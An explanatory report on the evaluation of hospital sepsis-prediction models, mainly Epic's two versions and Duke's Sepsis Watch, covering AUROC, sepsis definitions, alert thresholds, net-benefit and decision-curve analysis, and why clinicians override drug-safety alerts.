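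| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per case, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

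The first version kept running in the background on the same patients, so the researchers could compare the two directly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The second version did better at every site and every threshold. Only the second version was trained locally, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from local training rather than the new design.

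The gap between vendor and hospital figures also largely closed. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, within the independent range of 0.82 to 0.92. This time both sides used much the same definition of sepsis.

The second version also gave more warning before clinicians acted. When Wong and colleagues moved the time cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

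In the 2021 Michigan study, the first version of the sepsis model caught 33% of cases with a specificity of 83%. The second version caught 60% with the same specificity, a large improvement for patients with sepsis, but staff would still face about as many false alarms. It would flag roughly 19% of encounters, compared with 18% for the first version, and 13% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 12%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different patients.

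The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit until a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. At Emory it falls to 54%. Many of the excluded patients may have been so visibly ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but hospitals should know that the software does not cover every patient who arrives.

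The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient qualify as having sepsis under Sepsis-3, so a false alarm can be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new model arrived, and they note that at each site it replaced an existing sepsis alert. These facts make a large effect less likely, but they don't rule the effect out.

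### Counting patients and counting alerts

In the table, 13% of Michigan's alerts were right, or about one in eight, counting each encounter once. But staff would need 35 evaluations to find a case for the same alerts if every score is counted, and a score above the threshold is then right only if sepsis begins within the next 12 hours.

Since the model produces a score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for three days without developing sepsis has 288 high scores. This is one false alarm if counted by encounter and 288 if counted by score. No hospital would send all of those alerts, and most silence the alert for some hours after it first appears. Counting by score therefore overstates the false alarms that staff receive, but counting by encounter can understate them, because it treats an alert on Monday as correct even if sepsis begins on Friday.

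Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model's second version both by patient and by score, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently and without local training. Its AUROC was 0.86 by patient, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 by score, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

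The researchers argue that the usual evaluation method favours the model. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score in the entire stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The results also excluded any false alarm more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis.

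The 0.62 is unusually low. The four retrained models had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when counted by score over 12 hours. The lack of local training may explain part of the difference, and so may the method of calculation. Tuttle and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for each hour after admission, starting two hours into the stay, so their figure leaves out the first hours, when high scores were most common. Their AUROC of 0.86 when each patient was counted once suggests that the new design performs reasonably well by the usual measure, even in a hospital that has not retrained it.

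Silencing alerts can also do harm. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had suppressed the alerts that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues simulated the same pause and found far fewer alerts, but the share of correct ones stayed low.

### One model under three definitions

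The second version's improvement depends partly on Sepsis-3, which is both its training label and the usual standard for testing it. Dutta and colleagues applied two other official definitions, which serve different purposes, to its scores at Mass General Brigham. These definitions change the AUROC, the percentage of correct alerts and the warning time. The percentages of correct alerts and warning times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

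| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Clinical research and building models | Federal reporting on hospital quality | Public-health surveillance |
| What sets the time of onset | Cultures or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ failure | Cultures, antibiotics or organ failure |
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
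| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Many of the differences between the definitions come from their purposes. Sepsis-3 is meant to identify which patients with a suspected infection are likely to do badly, so it accepts fairly weak evidence of infection. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases consistently across the country. It requires several days of antibiotics, which nobody can have observed by the time an alert would be useful. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals' sepsis care. A hospital worried about its SEP-1 results could fairly quote the AUROC of 0.94, but it would be choosing the definition under which the fewest patients have sepsis.

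The warning times depend just as much on the definition. A median of 1.4 hours may be too short for a busy ward to examine a patient, take cultures and start treatment, while 4.5 hours could be enough. The figures differ partly because each definition measures warning time from a different event.

None of these onset times necessarily marks when treatment should begin. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alert 3.4 hours before onset would therefore come more than three hours after the point at which they would have begun treatment. The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis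 when reading about a case than during a busy shift. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to check which definition of onset is used to measure a tool's warning time.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with only the scores from before clinicians acted, and the model performed about as well in most cases. Using only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and reduced it slightly for SEP-1. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

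The lactate test may be the hardest of these because a lactate order is often the earliest sign of concern. In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, it was the first of the four orders in 47% of sepsis cases. But another measure of performance, which gives more weight to the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate test. Losing information would not normally improve a model's performance, so the rise suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared.

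### Sicker patients are harder to rank

A model's AUROC depends on which patients without sepsis it is tested on, but not directly on how common sepsis is. Most people who come to an emergency department with a sprained ankle have normal vital signs, so a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. In intensive care, ranking is harder because many patients without sepsis also have low blood pressure, a fast pulse and failing organs.

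The invented ward of 1,000 patients shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.75 for the 40 patients with sepsis and the 960 without it. Now add 2,000 emergency visitors with minor complaints, whom the model ranks below the patients with sepsis 96% of the time. The AUROC becomes

(960 × 0.75 + 2,000 × 0.96) ÷ 2,960 = 0.89

The model has not changed, and it finds nobody with sepsis any sooner.

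In Dutta and colleagues' data, the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across all encounters, but 68% of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. When the researchers grouped scores by the patient's location at the time and measured how well they predicted sepsis onset within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUROC also varied by age in Tuttle and colleagues' study. It was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

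Patient mix explains some of the variation between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a test of the model's first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. However, a hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had a lower AUROC (0.60) than one with a rate of 8.2% (0.70).

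Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with the second version. It performed better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and OHSU, where the study covered only large referral centres with more complex patients. Local training did not remove the difference. A hospital with many very ill patients may have the most to gain from a good warning system, but the AUROC there is likely to be lower than the published average.

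### What an average can hide

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. But all three sepsis studies tested the first version, and nine of their 11 sets of results came from the nine-hospital network. The other two came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods. Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital will find.

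In the same review, the gap between hospital and vendor results varied by tool. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The gap may be small because hospitals record when both events happen, whereas researchers have to reconstruct the onset of sepsis. The end-of-life index had a larger gap, with an average of 0.76 against Epic's 0.89, even though death is a very clear outcome. Two of its three studies covered only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 and over in the general population and found 0.82, so patient mix again appears to account for part of the gap.

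Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair description of the newer product, but Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second. The older results are the relevant ones for patients at organisations using the first version.

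### Separating model, label, timing and patients

Several of these studies changed one thing while keeping most others the same, which makes it possible to compare the size of each effect.

| What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model: first version to second | Patients, label and timing in four health systems | 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92 |
| Label: Adult Sepsis Event, Sepsis-3, SEP-1 | Second version and the encounters it scored | 0.85, 0.89, 0.94 |
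| Timing: before sepsis criteria to before treatment | First version, label and hospital | 0.62 to 0.47 |
| Patients: nine hospitals | First version | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Patients: all encounters to those admitted through the emergency department | Second version and label | 0.89 to 0.75 |

A different timing or set of patients can thus change the AUROC about as much as a new model does. A buyer comparing two vendors' AUROCs needs to check the cut-off and the patients as well as the label.

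These effects cannot be added up to explain the original gap between 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, because Epic's and Michigan's tests differed in label, timing and patients at once. Testing the model on Michigan's patients with Epic's original billing-based label, then changing the label and the cut-off one at a time, could separate the causes. Vendor and hospital results agree more closely for the second version, which suggests that the label mattered a great deal, but Epic also changed the algorithm and introduced local training in that version.

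### A model that transferred well

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, shows that a sepsis tool can keep its accuracy at a new health system without local training. Duke's researchers built it from their hospital's records for 2014 and 2015 and put it into use in 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site, compared with 0.88 at Duke on patients from the original period and 0.94 on later ones.

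The test design limited several sources of variation. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, explains that the researchers used their own previously developed definition of sepsis. This definition combines signs of inflammation, evidence of organ damage and an order for blood cultures, so it does not depend on billing codes. The researchers counted an alert as correct only if the patient met the definition within 12 hours, and they silenced further alerts for eight hours. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct, and the average warning time was 3.4 to 4.9 hours. The share of correct alerts is similar to that of Epic's second version, although Epic's test was easier because it had no 12-hour limit.

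Some of the researchers had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and they tested it on past records. They measured warning time up to when patients met the definition of sepsis. A doctor had ordered cultures by then, so some of the alerts may have followed a clinician's suspicion. The study covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, which is also where Epic's second model performed best. Summa's results therefore provide little evidence about patients who develop sepsis after a week on a ward.

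## How alert thresholds trade missed cases against false alarms

Wong and colleagues compared hospitals at a shared sensitivity of 60%, but a hospital that uses the alerts needs a reason for its own threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms. When a hospital sets a threshold, it therefore accepts a certain number of false alarms for each additional case it catches, even if nobody there has discussed that number.

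The average number of false alarms per catch can understate how many a lower threshold adds for each extra catch. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the tool catches 24 of the 40 patients with sepsis and raises 163 false alarms, or 6.8 per catch. Suppose a lower threshold would catch four more patients and add 76 false alarms. The average would rise only to 8.5, but each extra catch would bring 19 false alarms. Whether the extra catches are worth the false alarms depends on the harm of a missed case and of a needless examination, which sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC do not measure.

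### Putting catches and false alarms on one scale

Net benefit converts false alarms into the same unit as caught cases and subtracts them from the cases caught. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares it to the profit of a merchant who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, and who needs an exchange rate to know whether the trade made a profit. For alerts, the exchange rate is the number of false alarms that one caught case is worth.

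Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would examine up to 20 patients to find one with sepsis has a p of 1 in 20, or 5%. She accepts 19 false alarms per catch, so each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a catch, which is p ÷ (1 − p). The ward had 0.024 catches and 0.163 false alarms per patient, which gives 0.024 − 0.163 × 1/19, or about 0.015. The alerts are worth as much to her as finding 15 patients with sepsis per 1,000 with no false alarms.

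| p | False alarms accepted per catch | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of alerting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.015 | −0.011 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.006 | −0.067 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.017 | −0.200 |

Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero. The tool does better only if p is below 24/187, or about 13%, so the hospital must be willing to accept at least about seven false alarms per catch. Alerting on everyone would find the 16 patients the tool misses but add 797 false alarms, about 50 for each extra catch. The tool is therefore the best of the three options for a hospital that would accept between about 7 and 50 false alarms per catch.

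In some fields, acting on everyone is normal practice. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, whose doctors would usually send them all for a biopsy. Of these men, 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new test would send only 72 for a biopsy and find 22 of the cancers. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, the net benefit is 0.164 with the test and 0.167 if all 100 men have a biopsy. The test would spare 25 men a needless biopsy, but by that doctor's standard, that does not make up for the three cancers it would miss.

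A hospital with a p of 20% could keep its sepsis model and raise the alert threshold, which might bring false alarms below four per case caught. If the model is well calibrated, the hospital can set the threshold at p. Scores from Epic's second model are not probabilities, so a hospital using it would have to use its own records to find the score at which the risk of sepsis reaches 20%.

### Where p comes from

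The value of p depends on how much good a catch does and how much harm a false alarm does. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They suppose that 95 in 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 whose cancer is found, so finding the cancer spares 80 in 100 women that outcome. Unneeded surgery seriously harms 5 in 100 women without cancer. A catch therefore does 16 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, which makes p 1/17, or about 6%.

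The harm of a false alarm depends on how staff respond. If a sepsis alert sends a nurse to examine the patient, a false alarm takes some of the nurse's time. If the alert leads a doctor to start antibiotics at once, a false alarm also risks side effects in a patient who may have no infection, so p should be higher. The formula reflects this harm only if the people who set p allow for it.

A more effective treatment lowers p, the risk above which treating a patient does more good than harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, p is 10%, and if it prevents one in five, p falls to 5%.

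### Statistical rules that hide the judgement

Developers often use a formula to choose the threshold. A common one is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The developer picks the threshold with the highest index, without having to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

The index sets that value anyway. On the ward, one more catch raises sensitivity by 1/40 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/960, so the index rises as long as each extra catch brings fewer than 24 false alarms. On a ward where only 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the limit is 99 false alarms, and in a unit where 200 of 1,000 have it, the limit is four. Missing a case of sepsis is not about 25 times worse on that ward than in that unit. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives the example of lung cancer, which is more common in men. A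 doctor who used the index separately for each sex would be giving a missed cancer a different weight in men than in women.

Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment and a high tolerance for false alarms makes sense. But someone has to check that the implied exchange rate is reasonable. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, checked it for a model of death from heart disease, where the index gave a cut-off of about 31%. As p moved away from 31%, using that cut-off soon had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody.

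Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising Youden's index implicitly makes the prevalence the best threshold. In Wynants and colleagues' data for the ovarian model, 41% of the women had cancer. Per 1,000 women, a threshold of 41% would miss about 70 cancers and recommend surgery for 71 women without cancer, while a threshold of 6% would miss 8 cancers and recommend surgery for 230 women without cancer. With the illustrative harms above, about 121 women would die or become severely ill at the 41% threshold, compared with 80 at the 6% threshold.

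Other simple rules for setting the threshold also rest on unstated judgements. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. The ward's tool makes 179 errors, made up of 16 missed cases and 163 false alarms. Sending no alerts would produce only 40 errors, all missed cases, so a ward following this rule would switch the tool off. Fixing the sensitivity means accepting however many false alarms come with each correct alert. At the 60% sensitivity that Wong and colleagues used, staff would get about three false alarms per correct alert at OHSU and nearly seven at Michigan.

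### One threshold, different workloads

The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get a very different number of alerts. Alert rates at a single threshold can also differ between groups of patients within one health system. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for initial evaluation, at their three Boston-area hospitals. Their figures imply that it flagged about 1% of hospitalisations among patients under 34 and 35% among patients over 69. It caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older group.

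A ward for older people would therefore get far more alerts than a maternity ward at the same alert threshold. Some of the difference is justified, since sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group. But about 14% of the alerts in that group were correct, compared with 23% in the youngest, so staff on the older people's ward would have more false alarms for each correct alert.

Scores were also more likely to reach the threshold soon after admission: 13.6% did so in the first two hours of a stay, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. Much of the work of responding to alerts would therefore fall on emergency departments, whatever the average for the hospital.

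### What the formula leaves out

Net benefit, as written above, assumes that someone answers every alert. If the ward's staff have time for only 100 of the 187 alerts and take them in the order they arrive, they will find about 13 of the 24 patients, and the net benefit at a p of 5% will fall from 0.015 to 0.008. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under such limits the "realized net benefit". They calculate it for a hypothetical model that recommends admission to intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but each false positive then does more harm.

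A hospital's capacity to respond to alerts can change quickly. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

A hospital can instead start from the number of alerts that staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for a warning system in intensive care, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with staff before training the model. In its example, the software scores 20 patients six times a day. If staff will accept two alerts a day, the software can flag at most 1.7% of the 120 daily scores. The budget limits the staff's workload, but it does not show whether the missed cases are acceptable. If p would justify ten alerts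 a day and staff can answer only two, the hospital has a reason to hire more staff or find a quicker way to check patients.

The formula also counts each patient once, no matter how many alerts they set off. If each of the 163 patients without sepsis sets off three alerts and nurses respond to every one, they do 489 needless examinations. Counting all 489 at a p of 5% puts the net benefit just below zero.

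Some correct alerts concern patients whom staff are already treating. If the same share of the ward's 24 catches lacked timely antibiotics as in the 2021 Michigan study (183 of 843), only about five would be new. Counting the other 19 as wasted alerts lowers the net benefit at a p of 5% to −0.005. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, avoids this problem by crediting a model only with what it adds to clinicians' usual decisions.

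### What silencing can and cannot fix

With an eight-hour silence after each alert, a patient whose score stays above the threshold for three days sets off nine alerts instead of 288. If she does not have sepsis, all nine are still false, and each of the 163 patients the ward's tool wrongly flags would still set off at least one false alert.

A false alarm can also start a silence that delays the alert for a real illness. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 8 a.m. and a nurse finds nothing wrong. At noon the patient develops an infection, but the software cannot send another alert until 4 p.m. Delays like this may explain the poor result of Tuttle and colleagues' silencing simulation. A shorter silence would make these delays less likely but allow more repeat alerts.

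Silencing alerts may also depend on staff completing extra steps. In the intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, the software kept sending sepsis alerts unless a nurse had filled in a screening form exactly as designed. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that the unit received more than twice as many alerts as desirable, often after staff had already recognised sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. Preventing those requires changing the trigger, since a longer silence would only space them out.

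Hospitals can test alert settings on past records. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* simulated alerts from a model for children's intensive care at several thresholds, with scores every 1, 2 or 12 hours and silencing periods of 0, 12 or 24 hours.

### When staff cannot agree on p

The main objection to net benefit is that the threshold p is subjective and staff may not be able to state it reliably. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ovarian surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 needless operations for each cancer found, and at 40%, only three for every two cancers. Better data may not settle which threshold to use, because reliable estimates of the harms are rare and, as Wynants and colleagues note, doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently.

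A hospital can test a range of thresholds without agreeing on one. For each threshold, it calculates the net benefit of using the tool, of acting on every patient, and of acting on none, then plots the results as a decision curve. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced this method. To set the range, staff only need to rule out unreasonable thresholds. In an example from Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper, a urologist rejects any threshold below 5% for a prostate biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He also cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer were above 20%.

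If the ward's staff all put p between 5% and 10%, their disagreement doesn't matter, because the tool beats both alternatives throughout that range. If their values range from 5% to 20%, whether the tool beats both depends on whose value the hospital uses. In such cases, Vickers and colleagues (2019) recommend calling the benefit unproven or limiting the claim to settings with particular preferences. The staff could also narrow their disagreement to whether they would accept seven false alarms to catch one case of sepsis.

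Analysts have to choose the range of thresholds before they look at the decision curve. The guide warns against choosing the threshold at which a model looks best, because the harms of missed cases and false alarms should determine the threshold. It also answers the objection that the threshold probability, p, is unknowable. If nobody can tell whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, the prediction cannot help anyone decide what to do.

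A decision curve cannot show how clinicians will respond to the alerts, because the calculation assumes that they act whenever the predicted risk is above the threshold and never when it is below. Vickers and colleagues accept that an anxious doctor, for example, may recommend a biopsy despite a low predicted risk, and they suggest also studying how a model affects doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes.

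## Why clinicians override alerts and what an override shows

Decision curves assume that clinicians act on every alert, but clinicians override most of the alerts researchers have studied, either by dismissing them or by continuing against their advice. Most of the evidence concerns drug-safety warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An override rate alone cannot show whether the software or the clinicians are at fault.

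### Override rates by type of alert

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug-safety alerts. The table gives the lowest and highest results from the studies listed in the review. These differ somewhat from the ranges in the review's summary. The last two columns come from one large study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues. An appropriate override is one that reviewers later judged reasonable.

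| Reason for the alert | Overridden, all studies | Appropriate overrides, all studies | Overridden, Nanji | Appropriate overrides, Nanji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% | 77% | 92% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% | 29% | 82% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% | 78% | 12% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 61–85% | 57–83% | 85% | 57% |
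| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | – | – |

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at about the same rate, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

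Overall override rates vary partly because hospitals show different mixes of alerts. In Nanji and colleagues' study, duplicate-drug warnings made up a third of the alerts, and prescribers overrode them less often than other alerts. If the practices had switched those warnings off, the overall override rate would have risen from 53% to about 65%, even if prescribers had responded to the remaining alerts in the same way.

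Override rates also vary by setting. In one study in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Some researchers count an alert as overridden if the clinician never responded to it, while others count only alerts that someone actively dismissed. A hospital that sets a low alert threshold will also give its staff more false alarms to override.

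### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers usually write criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert and revise them until the team agrees. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patient's chart and check the override against the criteria and published guidelines. For example, they may judge that a doctor was right to override an allergy warning if the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

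Reviewers on the same team tend to agree. In Poly and colleagues' review, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

Research teams can differ widely in how many overrides they judge appropriate. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers approved of 12% of interaction alert overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices over the same three years, reports that 68.2% of 496 such overrides were appropriate. Those practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and the researchers sampled overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Both facts would likely make appropriate overrides less common, so the two teams probably used different criteria.

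Small or unusual samples widen the ranges further. The 0% for interaction alerts in the table comes from only 15 overrides, all with "inaccurate warning" as the prescriber's stated reason.

### Four explanations for an override

An override can mean that the alert was wrong, that it was correct but the clinician already knew the information, that it was correct but impractical to follow, or that the clinician should have followed it. Each explanation calls for different evidence and a different response from the hospital.

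| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert was wrong | The chart lists an allergy that the patient does not have | The patient's history of taking the drug | Correct the record or the rule |
| The clinician already knew | The doctor has arranged blood tests to monitor an interaction | Test orders placed before the alert | Hide the alert when those orders exist |
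| The advice was impractical | No suitable alternative drug is available | The hospital's drug stock and the patient's other conditions | Suggest a workable alternative or involve a pharmacist |
| The clinician should have followed it | The doctor gives a full dose to a patient whose kidneys are failing | Independent chart review and the patient's later test results | Explain the danger more clearly or make the alert harder to dismiss |

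Researchers have found evidence for all four. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged each alert separately from the doctor's response. They found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%), covering 20 drugs, clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting many to be irrelevant, so the figure is probably lower than for drug alerts in general.

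That sample included 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. Since only 28 of all 382 alerts were relevant, at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an alert was useful just because a doctor did not override it.

Sepsis alerts often give clinicians information they already have, as most of the correct alerts in the 2021 Michigan study probably did. A nurse who dismissed one of those alerts might have been using her time well.

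*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) reviews nine studies of general practitioners' views. The doctors valued alerts as a way to keep care safe, but found many impractical because short appointments left no time to deal with them. Some saw the constant interruptions as a danger to patients.

Inappropriately overriding an alert can injure patients. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for such injuries, and all five reported that inappropriate overrides increased them. In one intensive care study, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with an actual or potential drug injury.

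### Why the stated reason often does not help

Many systems ask prescribers why they are overriding an alert. "Will monitor" is one of the most common answers, and O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that it reveals little about alert fatigue.

Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs that can together damage the kidneys and chooses "will monitor" when the warning appears. She may already have ordered blood tests, or she may mean to order them and forget. Or she may have picked the first option that let her continue. The log records the same two words in every case. To tell these cases apart, the hospital could check whether anyone ordered the tests and, if so, whether that was before or after the alert.

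Free-text reasons also may not reach the people who need to see them. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that some prescribers deferred to another person, although other users often cannot see override reasons. A doctor might write that the pharmacist will check the dose, and the pharmacist might never learn of it.

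Even a specific reason may be mistaken. In the study of prescribers who chose "inaccurate warning", reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 allergy overrides, most often because the patient had tolerated the drug before, but disagreed with all 15 interaction overrides. A hospital that accepted this reason without checking it would have fixed many faulty allergy alerts, but also removed interaction alerts that prescribers should have followed.

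### What counts as alert fatigue

Clinicians and researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, the idea that people stop responding properly to alerts after receiving too many, or too many irrelevant ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for measurable definitions of alert fatigue and found only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

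A clinician may override many alerts because the alerts are poor. To check whether fatigue is the cause, Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Clinicians who were simply worn out would be expected to override all types at similar rates. In Nanji and colleagues' study, the rates differed widely. Interaction alerts did not have the highest override rate, but a very high share of their overrides were inappropriate. Prescribers may therefore have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. Explaining that danger better could help, but showing fewer interaction alerts might remove some that matter.

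Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, adjusted for other causes such as seasonal workload. They have not yet tested this definition. It fits the idea of fatigue better than an override rate does because it requires a change over time and depends on whether responses were appropriate.

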